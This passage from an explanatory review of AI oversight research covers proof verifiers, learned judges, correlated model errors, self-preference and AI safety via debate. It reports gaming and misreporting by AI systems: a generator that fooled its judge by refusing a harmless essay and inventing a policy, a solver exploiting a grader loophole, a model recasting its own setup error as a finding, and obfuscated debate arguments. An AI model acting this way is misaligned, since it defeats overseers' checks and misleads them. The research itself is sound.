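The best human score on that Putnam was 90. The model's proofs for the solved problems passed all 64 checks, and it usually found real flaws in its proofs for the others. This suggests that wrong proofs rarely passed the final check, though the evidence is limited to 24 problems.

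DeepSeek's experts also graded DeepSeekMath-V2's proofs on IMO-ProofBench, the set of olympiad-style problems later used to test Aletheia. It outscored DeepMind's gold-medal version of Deep Think on the basic half and scored 61.9% on the advanced half. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), another DeepSeek model graded the proofs, and DeepSeekMath-V2 averaged 73.8% on the advanced half. That score may be higher because the grading model was more generous than the experts.

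Other results in the paper rely on scores from DeepSeek's own verifier. By those scores, DeepSeekMath-V2 beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five categories of a private set of 91 problems. On problems shortlisted for the 2024 IMO, its proofs improved with repeated self-review, and the proofs it rated highest scored better than average. These results are weaker evidence because the generator had trained to write proofs that this verifier scores highly and to predict its scores. They would look good even if the generator and verifier missed the same kinds of errors.

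### Wrong proofs that survive refinement

Repeated criticism can also make a wrong proof harder to detect. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (Dang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses "cognitive well" to describe refinement that settles on a wrong proof that both the solver and its grader rate as basically correct. Each round removes faults the grader detects, until only those it misses or treats as minor remain.

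They cite a test of Yichen Huang and Lin Yang's solver–verifier pipeline on the advanced half of IMO-ProofBench. For 28 of the 30 problems, the pipeline produced a proof that its internal grader gave full marks five times in a row, but most of these proofs were completely wrong. Dang and colleagues found that the solver exploited a loophole in the grader's instructions. They suspect that similar failures explain why DeepSeek checks every proof 64 times, at an estimated cost of up to $3,000 per problem.

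Their own remedy is to have the system pick a claim that the proof depends on and separate it from the rest of the argument. One fresh copy of the model then tries to prove the claim while another tries to disprove it. A successful disproof can expose an error that the grader missed when it read the whole argument. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, this method scored 87.6% on the same problems at about $9 each, according to an automatic grader that had reference solutions.

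### Giving the meta-verifier an answer key

*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) changed the meta-verifier so that missed errors count. Experts read each training proof in full and marked its fatal and minor errors. The meta-verifier compares a verifier's analysis with the expert's, and an analysis that overlooks a fatal error loses reward. This comparison is fairly easy, and the meta-verifier agreed with human assessors 96.7% of the time.

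They tested successive versions of their verifier on 94 proofs held back from training:

| Version | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.1% | 48.4% |
| Reward for the verdict only | 65.5% | 32.7% |
| Reward for the verdict and the reasons | 66.1% | 27.9% |
| With more expert labels and repaired proofs | 81.4% | 23.0% |
| Accepting only if all eight checks agree | 79.4% | 15.0% |

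Rewarding the reasons reduced false acceptances by about five percentage points compared with rewarding the verdict alone. That is only a few proofs in a test of this size. The extra training data and the eight checks contributed more.

General-purpose models still miss many errors. On a larger set of 888 proofs, GPT-5.5 accepted 27% of the invalid ones at its highest reasoning setting, and Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 62%. In about a quarter of the cases where GPT-5.5 correctly rejected a proof, its reasons did not match the experts' closely enough. A reward based only on the verdict would have given these cases full credit, which is the loophole DeepSeek had found. A model's ability to avoid a type of error is also not a reliable sign that it can notice one. GPT-5.5 made few reasoning or structural errors in its own proofs but overlooked many such errors when judging other proofs.

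### Dropping the self-assessment

NVIDIA's entry for the 2026 IMO, described in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026), kept most of DeepSeek's reward but set the weight of the self-assessment part to zero and left the checking to separate calls. Three versions of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra wrote the proofs. Two of them also acted as verifiers, each judging a proof eight times, and the system accepted the proof only if all 16 judgments gave it full marks. The system scored 30 out of 42 points, one more than a gold medal required. This result shows that a generator can do well without the self-assessment reward, but it doesn't show whether the reward would have helped.

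The researchers also tested different acceptance rules on 300 proofs:

| Rule | Wrong proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 judgments give full marks | 1.1% | 81.3% |
| At least 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% |
| At least 12 of 16 | 25.4% | 30.9% |

A rule that rejects four-fifths of correct proofs can still be useful in this system, because those proofs stay in the pool and can still be accepted later. Accepting a wrong proof is more harmful because it ends the search for that problem.

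A jury of models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic decided which of the 300 proofs were correct, so the test could not reveal errors that the jury also missed. Some of these errors showed up in the competition, where both the Nemotron verifiers and the jury valued the six submitted proofs at about 32 points, two more than the official graders awarded. The whole difference came from Problems 3 and 6, where the official graders gave one point each. In the test itself, a simple counterexample refuted the answer in one accepted proof. Every version of Nemotron gave that proof full marks in all 24 judgments, so no voting rule could have caught the error.

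*FABSVer* (2026) instead trained models to solve a maths problem and verify the solution in a single response. The models went through a "free-riding" stage before they learned to verify, so an early rise in reward may not mean that a model has learned to check its work.

### When a generator trains against a judge

DeepSeek and NVIDIA both used learned judges to train their generators, which can change how reliable a judge is. A judge's false acceptance rate reflects the errors the generator currently makes. Training then makes high-scoring responses more likely, including wrong ones. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that models trained directly on the scores of learned step graders can exploit those graders' quirks without reasoning any better.

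Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, studied this with general requests, which have no answer key. They treated the open model gpt-oss-120b as the "gold standard" and had it score responses from 0 to 9. They then trained smaller Qwen3 models to imitate its scores. Some of these judges gave a score immediately, while others were trained on the gold-standard model's written reasoning and reasoned before scoring. Finally, the researchers trained generators to earn high scores from the small judges and had the gold-standard model score the generators' responses.

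Generators trained with judges that scored immediately eventually earned close to 9 from those judges, while their scores from the gold-standard model fell. Larger judges only delayed this. When the judges reasoned before scoring, the generators' scores from the gold-standard model rose too, which looked like real improvement.

A generator based on Llama 3.1 8B had learned a trick that fooled the gold-standard model. Asked for an essay on habits that lead to success, for example, the generator refused, claimed that a policy prohibited such essays, and added a note praising the refusal as correct. It then made up the text of the policy. The researchers inspected about 100 responses and found the same strategy throughout. They rewrote the gold-standard model's instructions to warn against the trick, but the trick still fooled it.

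The trick also worked on a different judge, GPT-4.1, which compares responses in pairs on the creative-writing part of the Arena-Hard benchmark. This small generator scored 89.6% there, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%.

Accuracy on a fixed test would not have predicted how differently the two kinds of judge behaved in training. On a scale where 100 means perfect agreement with the gold-standard model, an immediate judge with 14 billion weights scored 87.8 and a reasoning judge with 8 billion scored 89.3. Agreement with a stronger model was also a poor safeguard, because the generators that did best by that measure had learned to deceive the stronger model.

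Proofs are probably less exposed to this kind of trick. A refusal does not prove a theorem, and DeepSeek's verifier scores the proof without using the generator's self-assessment. The expert-graded competition results also show that DeepSeekMath-V2 learned to write real proofs. *QED-Nano* (2026) looked for exploitation directly in a small proof-writing model that, with extra computation, performs about as well as DeepSeekMath-V2. A human evaluator read a sample of the small model's proofs and found no clear sign that it had learned to exploit its grader, Gemini 3 Pro. The grader occasionally gave slightly higher scores than the human did, and the two differed substantially on only one problem, Problem 2 of the 2025 IMO.

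## Verifiers from the same and from different model families

Developers often have a second model check the first. This could help because any second check gives errors another chance to be noticed. It could also help because the second model makes different mistakes.

Suppose a developer requires approval from three verifiers, each of which accepts 20% of a generator's wrong answers. If their mistakes are independent, all three will accept a wrong answer with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. If they always give the same verdict, 20% of wrong answers will still get through.

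Real verifiers usually fall in between. If every verifier accepts the same 10% of wrong answers, and each independently accepts one in nine of the rest, then each accepts 20% of wrong answers overall (0.1 + 0.9 × 1/9). All three would unanimously accept 10.1%, and even a hundred verifiers would unanimously accept 10%. The table applies these cases to the earlier example of 600 correct and 400 wrong answers, where each verifier accepts 90% of the correct ones.

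| Three verifiers | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent mistakes | 3 | 437 | 99% |
| A shared blind spot, otherwise independent | 40 | 437 | 92% |
| Identical verdicts | 80 | 540 | 87% |

The individual verifiers have the same error rates in every row, so a developer who tested them one at a time would see no difference.

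### Checking oneself, a relative or a stranger

Lu and colleagues, who introduced verifier gain, used it to study 37 open-weight models on nine benchmarks, including Sudoku, competition maths and questions about social science. They compared three arrangements:

- In self-verification, a model judges its own solutions.
- In intra-family verification, it judges solutions from other models in its family, as when a large Llama 3 model checks a small one.
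- In cross-family verification, it judges solutions from another family, as when Llama 3 checks Qwen3.

The main comparison used 21 models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families, with 0.5 to 72 billion weights. On average, the gain was smallest when models checked themselves and largest when they checked models from another family. Models that solved more problems also gave more accurate verdicts overall. However, they accepted a larger share of the wrong answers from themselves or others in their family, and a slightly smaller share of those from other families.

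Accuracy can hide this weakness. If a generator is right 90% of the time, a verifier that approves everything is also right 90% of the time, yet its gain is zero. To test whether gain predicts practical benefits, Lu and colleagues had generators retry until a verifier accepted an answer, for up to ten attempts. Across 144 pairings, gain predicted the improvement well, and better with ten attempts than with three.

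To measure similarity directly, they then converted each solution from 12 of the models into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and compared the generator's embeddings with the verifier's. The more similar the two models' solutions were, the more wrong answers the verifier accepted. Across the 108 cross-family pairings, the gain also fell as similarity rose. Within families, the gains were too small to show a clear trend.

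Lu and colleagues interpret this as a bias toward solutions that resemble the verifier's own. That may be right, but models that make the same mistakes also tend to write similar solutions, so the similarity could reflect shared errors rather than a preference for familiar text.

The family labels are also imperfect, because DeepSeek made its R1 models of this size by training Qwen and Llama models on R1's output. Some models labeled as different families are therefore related, which probably makes the advantage of a verifier from a different family look smaller than it would be if the models were unrelated.

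Reinforcement learning widened the difference between self-verification and cross-family verification. It raised the accuracy of Qwen3 models as solvers by an average of 35.4% and made them much better at checking answers from other model families. But they also accepted more of their own wrong answers and gained less from self-verification.

Verification also helped more with logic puzzles, Sudoku and maths than with questions that require specialised knowledge. Lu and colleagues count matrix multiplication among the less checkable tasks, saying that it offers the verifier no shortcut. Freivalds' test does provide one, although it saves little work for small matrices.

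### Does self-checking improve with scale?

These results seem to conflict with *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which found that the benefit of self-verification grew with the amount of computation used in pre-training, the initial training on large amounts of text. The researchers had each model write 128 answers to a problem and score them, then kept the high-scoring answers. Their "generation–verification gap", the accuracy of the kept answers minus the accuracy of all the answers, is essentially verifier gain.

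However, Song and colleagues saw steady growth in the relative gap with some methods of checking, but no similar trend in the absolute gap. The relative gap is the improvement divided by the room left for improvement. If checking raises one model's accuracy from 60% to 70%, the absolute gap is 10 points and the relative gap is 10/40, or 25%. If it raises a stronger model's accuracy from 90% to 94%, the absolute gap is only 4 points but the relative gap is 4/10, or 40%. Lu and colleagues measured absolute gains, so the two studies may disagree less than they appear to.

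The two studies also tested different models. Song and colleagues used older base models, which had only been pre-trained. Lu and colleagues suggest that newer reasoning models gain little from a separate check because they already check their work while solving. They searched the models' solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and "that's wrong", and found them in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

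This would explain both the high rate of false acceptance and the low gain. Suppose a model makes 400 errors, and its check during solving catches and corrects 320 of them. If the model then repeats the same check on its finished answers, it will accept all 80 errors that the check missed the first time.

But counting phrases does not show that the checks work. Kang and colleagues found that reasoning models' reflections after a first answer seldom correct it. If checks during solving correct so little, they cannot have already achieved much of the possible gain from checking. The errors that remain in stronger models' answers may instead be ones these models are especially unlikely to recognise, whether or not they have already checked.

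Song and colleagues also changed the generator and verifier separately. The gap was larger with a more capable verifier and smaller with a more capable generator, apparently because the more capable generator's errors were harder to detect. A weak verifier from a different family may therefore miss errors that a stronger one from the generator's own family would catch. Developers of the most capable models may have no stronger verifier to use.

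Self-checking barely helped on trivia questions. Qwen2 with 72 billion parameters answered 41.5% correctly, and choosing among its own answers raised this by less than 0.3 percentage points. Davidson and colleagues had found that models could often recognise facts they could not recall, but Song and colleagues' models had to judge their own wrong answers.

On small 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles, the same Qwen2 model got 8.8% right, and self-checking added 17 percentage points. The smaller Qwen2 models gained almost nothing or did slightly worse, even though checking a Sudoku is easy in principle. They seem to have been unable to carry out the check.

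Combining different ways of asking the same model also helped. Song and colleagues used three methods. One measured the probability the model gave to the word "Correct". In the other two, the model reasoned in writing, then gave either a yes-or-no verdict or a score from 1 to 10. For the largest Qwen2 model, each method alone gave a gap of 2.1 to 2.5 points, while keeping only answers that passed all three gave 3.65. The verdicts from different methods were only weakly correlated, even though they came from the same model.

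### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Software engineers had faced the problem of correlated errors decades earlier. In N-version programming, which dates from 1978, several people independently write the same program from one specification. A computer runs all the versions and takes the majority result, so with three versions, two correct ones can outvote a faulty one.

Knight and Leveson point out in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* that the method depends on separately written programs failing independently. For their 1986 study, 27 programmers at two universities each wrote a version of the same program. The engineer Jack Ganssle recounts that each version went through a million automated tests, and that many versions failed in exactly the same way on the same inputs. In *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*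 (1990), Brilliant, Knight and Leveson report that the individual versions were extremely reliable, but that several failed together far more often than independence would predict.

Even when programmers don't copy one another, their programs will fail together more often than independent failures would if some inputs are harder to handle than others. Suppose that 99% of inputs cause no trouble, and that on the other 1% each programmer has a 10% chance of making a mistake. Each version then fails on one input in 1,000. Two versions both fail on 1% × 10% × 10% of inputs, or one in 10,000, which is a hundred times the one in a million expected if their failures were independent. The same applies to two language models whose mistakes are random but more likely on the same problems.

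Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that they had examined only one aspect of the method, whether the versions fail independently. Their result does not mean that extra versions are useless. Lecture slides from the University of Washington's *Probably not* describe the likely benefit of extra versions as additive, not multiplicative. In the example above, requiring two versions to agree still removes 90% of the failures, but it would have removed 99.9% if the versions failed independently.

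For life-critical software, such as aircraft controls, even measuring the benefit may be impossible. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment can establish independence at the very low failure rates such software requires, and that the other arguments for independence are too weak to justify assuming it.

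Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports new interest in the method now that AI has made programs much cheaper to write. Knight and Leveson's programmers at least had different educations and habits, whereas versions written by one model all come from the same weights.

### Shared mistakes across language models

Models from different companies still learn from much of the same public text. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, found that their wrong answers to multiple-choice questions were systematically correlated, and used the patterns to group the models.

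Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured this on a much larger scale in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They took pairs of models and measured how often, on questions both got wrong, the two chose the same wrong answer.

| Source of the answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
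| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Two models on HELM, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the two models.

This kind of agreement weakens a verifier that solves the problem itself and approves any answer that matches its own. Suppose the verifier is wrong on half the questions that the generator gets wrong. If it then picks at random among three wrong options, it will accept about 17% of the generator's wrong answers (0.5 × 1/3). If it instead picks the generator's wrong option 60% of the time, it will accept 30%.

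Models from the same company shared more errors, but accuracy mattered more. On HELM, coming from the same company raised a pair's agreement by 2.2 percentage points. An increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy raised agreement by about 5.5 points, and by more if the other model was also accurate. Choosing a verifier from a different company is therefore a weak safeguard when both models are among the best. Some of the agreement could come from mistakes in the answer keys, since two good models would then give the same correct answer and both be marked wrong. Kim and colleagues note that Goel and colleagues also found, using a different measure, that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

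This need not contradict Lu and colleagues' finding that stronger solvers are better at checking other families. A stronger verifier makes fewer mistakes, so it can accept fewer wrong answers even if its remaining mistakes overlap more with the generator's. For example, if a weaker verifier is wrong on 50% of the generator's errors and agrees with the generator on half of those, it would accept 25% of the errors. A stronger verifier that is wrong on 30% and agrees on 60% of those would accept only 18%.

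Correlation also limits how much a large panel can achieve. If n verifiers have equally noisy scores and every pair has correlation ρ, averaging them reduces the noise as much as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent scores. With a correlation of 0.44, nine verifiers are worth about two independent ones, and ninety are worth only 2.2. Several recent studies address this problem. Those that *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) cites include one titled "Nine judges, two effective votes" and Josef Chen's work on a "co-failure ceiling" across 67 frontier models. A system that picks one of several models' answers cannot be right when all of them are wrong, however well it chooses.

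### Models that prefer their own work

A verifier can also favour its own output when there is no single right answer. This is called self-preference. It is hard to measure because a model's output may be better than the alternatives, so a fair test needs an outside judgment of quality.

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, had such a standard when it tested six models on tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, and that models preferred their own output to better human work. A model presumably writes what it rates highly, so a mistaken idea of good work will affect both its writing and its judging.

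One of Epoch's earlier tests shows how this can affect research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra set the limit on response length too low, so 22% of runs could not return an answer. Astra then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing, apparently without considering that its own setup could be at fault.

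More capable models may not be fairer judges. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports a study of 20 models in which Jinming Yang and colleagues found that greater capability did not reduce self-preference and could increase it. This fits Lu and colleagues' finding that better solvers accept more of their own wrong answers.

Something similar can happen even if a model cannot recognise its own writing. Kim and colleagues used some models as judges, marking other models' answers against the judge's own. A judge that is right 80% of the time would therefore give itself 100%. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, because it marked shared mistakes as correct. It underrated models more accurate than itself because it marked their correct answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong.

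### Combining weak verifiers

Correlated errors limit what a panel can do, but verifiers with partly different weaknesses can still be useful together. Jon Saad-Falcon and colleagues built Weaver on this principle and described it in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025). A generator writes many answers to each question, a varied set of imperfect verifiers scores them, and Weaver combines the scores, giving more weight to the verifiers it estimates are more reliable.

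Their results include curves fitted to the accuracy of a generator with 8 billion weights. On college-level exam questions, it was right about 64% of the time with one attempt. With 100 attempts, the curves give these figures:

- Taking the most common answer is right about 72% of the time.
- Weaver chooses a correct answer about 84% of the time.
- At least one of the 100 answers is correct about 98% of the time.

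Weaver therefore recovers a good part of the correct answers that the generator can produce but not reliably identify. On a harder exam, the curves show accuracy of about 58% for the most common answer, 68% for a naive ensemble that does not learn which verifiers are reliable, and 69% for Weaver. Most of the benefit there came from having many verifiers, and weighting them by reliability added little.

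To choose the weights without a large answer key, Weaver uses weak supervision, which estimates how accurate the verifiers are from how often they agree. The simplest version needs three verifiers whose errors are independent, each of which is better than chance and equally accurate on right and wrong answers. Let a₁ be twice the first verifier's accuracy minus 1, and let c₁₂ be twice the rate at which the first and second agree, minus 1. Then c₁₂ = a₁a₂, and the same holds for the other pairs, so

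a₁ = √(c₁₂ × c₁₃ / c₂₃).

Suppose the first and second verifiers agree on 74% of answers, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%. The values of c for these pairs are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, which makes a₁ equal to 0.8. The first verifier is therefore right 90% of the time, and the same calculation gives 80% for the second and 70% for the third, without anyone having to mark the answers.

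The calculation fails badly if the errors are not independent. Suppose the second verifier is instead an exact copy of the third, which is right 70% of the time. The two copies always agree, and each agrees with the first verifier on 66% of answers. The formula now gives an accuracy of 100% for both copies and only 66% for the first verifier, which is still right 90% of the time. More elaborate methods can allow for some correlation, but they require labelled answers or assumptions about which verifiers share errors.

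## Debate: two copies of a model argue before a judge

In debate, two AI systems argue over an answer in front of a judge, and each is rewarded for exposing the other's errors. Unlike verifiers on a panel, which score an answer separately, the debaters reply to each other. Both debaters can be copies of one model, so a useful check depends on their opposed rewards, not on different weights.

### The 2018 proposal

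Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed the method while working at OpenAI. They wanted people to be able to train AI systems on questions too hard for a person to judge unaided. The game works like this:

1. Two debaters, usually called Alice and Bob, see a question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements.
3. A human judge reads the exchange and decides who said the most true and useful things.
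4. One debater wins and the other loses, so neither can gain by cooperating.

In one example, someone asks where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. Each reply raises a fact the judge had overlooked. The debaters don't list every consideration, because a debater who can defeat the other's best point doesn't need to discuss the rest.

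The proposal depends on the claim that lying successfully is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, training should push both debaters towards honesty, because the opponent can easily win by refuting a false statement. Neither debater has to lie, and both may give the same answer. After training, the system can answer questions without holding a debate.

### Narrowing a disagreement to one number

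Irving and colleagues illustrate the method with a prime-counting problem. In a small version, the question is how many primes are below 16. The right answer is six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but Alice says seven. She must then say how many primes are in each half of the range, and Bob picks the half where he thinks her count is wrong. They repeat this until one number is left.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count for it | Her count for the lower half | Her count for the upper half | Bob challenges |
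|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 8–15 |
| 8–15 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 12–15 |
| 12–15 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 14–15 |
| 14–15 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 15 |

Alice is now committed to the claim that 15 is prime. The judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5, so Bob wins. The judge's only other task was to check at each step that Alice's two counts added up to the disputed total. Since that total was wrong, at least one of the two counts had to be wrong too. If Alice had answered six, she could have given true counts throughout, and Bob would have had no winning challenge.

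The number of rounds grows slowly with the size of the range. A debate about the primes below a billion takes about 30 halvings, and one about the primes below a trillion takes about 40. The judge never needs to count the primes, but Bob needs to know which of Alice's counts is wrong.

Irving and colleagues proved a general result: for any problem in the class PSPACE, there is a judge that runs quickly (in polynomial time) and reaches the right answer if both debaters play perfectly. PSPACE consists of the problems a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, however long it takes. It contains everything in NP and probably much more.

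Each turn in the debate lets the judge settle a more complex kind of question. If only Alice speaks, the judge can settle whether there is a statement x that passes the judge's check, which is an NP problem. If Bob replies, the judge can settle whether there is an x that passes the check for every reply y Bob could make. Further turns add more layers of "there is" and "for every", and any PSPACE problem can be written as a chain of these.

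The theorem assumes that the debaters always find the best move, no matter how much computation this takes, and that the judge applies its rule without mistakes. Irving and colleagues offer the theorem as an analogy and don't expect practical systems to solve all of PSPACE.

In interactive proofs, a single prover can also convince a quick verifier of any true PSPACE claim. However, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that single-prover methods need a problem with a precise mathematical definition, and fail when correctness depends on human judgments that the verifier can only request one at a time. Competition between two provers still works in that case, which is a reason to include a second prover.

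### One set of weights, two roles

Irving and colleagues suggest using the same weights for both debaters, so that neither is strong enough to tell lies the other can't refute. The two copies have different rewards. Bob gets more reward when the judge rejects Alice's answer, whereas a model reviewing its own answer often gains nothing by finding fault with it.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google DeepMind model through debate. The same weights produced a solution as Alice and a critique as Bob, and a weaker model voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. Each role's reward was its share of the votes, so six votes for Alice gave her 0.75 and Bob 0.25. In one version, Bob was instructed to confirm correct solutions and criticise only real flaws. He often conceded early in training but rarely did later,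 and he ended up behaving just like a Bob instructed to attack. The reward separated the roles more effectively than the instructions did, but it also taught Bob to quibble with correct answers.

Copies of a model also allow a kind of cross-examination that human debaters can't offer. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that dishonest human debaters would say something ambiguous and later choose whichever meaning suited them. Their remedy for AI debaters is to save a copy of the debater when it makes a statement. The opponent can later ask this copy what the statement meant, and the copy doesn't know how the debate has gone since. The debater must either commit to the details in advance or risk contradicting itself. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that nobody needs to store a second model, because they can run the same one with the later messages removed.

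Debate does not remove errors that both copies share. If one copy states a false belief stored in the weights, the other has the same belief and will not challenge it.

### Obfuscated arguments

Debate can also fail when both debaters know an argument is wrong. Barnes and Christiano tested the method with people as debaters and judges, mostly on physics questions. They fixed several problems but couldn't fix one they called obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater spreads a false case over so many steps that neither side can find the mistake.

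Suppose, for example, that Alice claims a huge number N is prime, when it is actually the product of two large primes that neither debater knows. Bob can run a quick test that shows N is not prime but does not reveal its factors. Alice divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that no range contains one. At least one of these claims is false, but Bob can't tell which without factoring N, and RSA encryption depends on this being infeasible. Whatever range he picks, he will almost certainly end up at a number that does not divide N, and the judge will find that Alice was right about that number.

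Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular trick would defeat a debate, because Bob could probably explain that testing for primes is easy and factoring is hard. They were more worried by the physics questions, where they could construct such arguments for every question they had been studying. Their recipe is roughly this:

1. Start with the answer you have to defend, whether or not it is true.
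2. Pick a related claim that is probably true if your answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if it is wrong.
3. Argue that this claim is true and that it supports your answer.
4. Defend the new claim in the same way, and repeat.

Eventually the debater either is defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything. The debater doesn't need to know which assumptions are false.

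If one step in 1,000 is wrong and nobody knows which, Bob can say only that each step has a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Ten random checks will find the error about 1% of the time. The judge can't reject arguments for being long, because honest ones can be long too. When Barnes and Christiano wrote out honest arguments for their physics questions, they had about 30 claims before they were halfway through. To favour the honest side, a judge often had to be at least 99% sure about a single small claim.

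They concluded that debate can be trusted only for arguments small enough for the debaters to find a single flaw by searching, or for arguments robust enough to survive a few flaws. They believe many important decisions can't be justified by either kind.

### Doubly-efficient debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues responded in 2023 by changing the debaters' tasks. Alice writes out her whole argument, Bob names one step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Alice could not use this method to prove that N is prime by ruling out every possible factor, because she would have too many checks to write out.

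The method is called doubly efficient because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge. The honest debater needs little more computation than it takes to solve the problem, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments stays fixed however long the argument is. A human rater could therefore help train a model to write legal contracts by reading a few sentences of each one.

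Human judgments vary, so debate also has a version for uncertain steps. In one example, a model reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves out a study because of a flaw in its methods. The model must estimate what share of human raters would agree that the study has this flaw, say three-quarters. If the other model objects, raters look at the study, and the first model wins if the share who agree is close enough to its estimate. This version also assumes that small changes in human judgments have only a small effect on the conclusion, and it needs more judgments when the conclusion is more sensitive to them.

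The guarantee requires an argument that a person could check in full, given enough time, and that the model can write out. It also assumes that the debaters can predict human judgments very accurately, and it doesn't cover questions on which people are consistently wrong. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the length of the argument matters because a model may reach a conclusion in a few steps that only another AI system could judge, while the version a person could judge is too long for the model to write out.

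### Prover–estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a method meant to keep the short debates of 2018 without requiring Bob to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, only says how probable each one is. Alice then picks a claim where she thinks Bob's estimate is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. The process repeats with that claim, and a human judges the last one. Alice earns a reward only if she gets the direction right, and its size depends on how far off Bob was.

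Suppose Alice again claims that N is prime and divides the possible factors into ten ranges. Bob gives each range a 10% chance of containing a factor. Alice doesn't know where the factors are either, so she will probably pick an empty range, where Bob is off by only 10 percentage points. If she divides that range into ten and tries again, he will be off by at most one point. She therefore gains almost nothing from her obfuscated argument, even though Bob never finds the error.

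The method has two guarantees. An estimator can win on average against any dishonest prover without using much more computation than the prover. An honest prover can win against any estimator if she knows whether her smaller claims are true and her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of those claims can't change the conclusion much.

For example, if two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, a quarter of those studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared. If each study has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of losing the majority is at most 4%. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this a stability of 4. But suppose a conclusion depends on all of 100 claims, each with a 1% chance of being false. Exactly one of them might be false every time, so the conclusion could always fail. Its stability is 100, which is much worse.

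If every argument for a true claim is unstable, the method rejects the claim. This is safer than accepting a false one, but it excludes many long chains of reasoning in which every step matters. The bound on Bob's effort also grows quickly with q, the number of smaller claims in each division. It includes a factor of 2^(3q), which is 512 for three claims and about a billion for ten. The reward that an honest Alice can count on shrinks with every level of the debate. With a stability of 4 and five levels below the original claim, it is 1/4^6, or 1/4,096.

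The main theorem in an earlier version was wrong because it defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities. Three researchers who later joined as authors found and corrected the error, and the corrected version appeared in July 2026. Beth Barnes had already commented on the post announcing the method, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), *Prover-Estimator Debate*. She was impressed by the technical work but didn't think it should much change people's views on whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. The stability requirement seems to support her view, since it excludes the kind of argument that she and Christiano had found hard to tell from an obfuscated one.

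### Judges who can't see the evidence

In Irving and colleagues' first experiment, a neural network judged which handwritten digit an image showed after seeing only six of its pixels. When the pixels were random, the judge was right 59.4% of the time. Then two debaters who could see the whole image each named a digit, one true and one false, and took turns choosing pixels to reveal in support of it. The judge picked the true digit 88.9% of the time. This fell to 74.4% when the lying debater did not have to name a digit in advance, so requiring that commitment helped the judge.

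The first experiments with text mostly used questions about a long passage that the judge couldn't read. In early experiments, short debates between people did not help the judge. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues got better results using language models as debaters and letting them quote from the passage. Their judges became more accurate when the debaters were trained to be more persuasive. But *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that the advantage is smaller when the judge can read the passage too. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from debaters finding evidence for the judge, not from better checking.

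Later in 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested debate on a wider range of tasks, including maths, coding and logic, where the judge could see the whole problem. Debate usually did better than consultancy, in which a model argues for an answer without an opponent, but it did not consistently do better than letting the judge answer the question directly.

In some of these comparisons, the researchers also told the consultant to defend a wrong answer half the time. This made consultancy look worse than it needs to, because a real adviser might give bad advice but would not be instructed to give it that often.

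### When a critic helps

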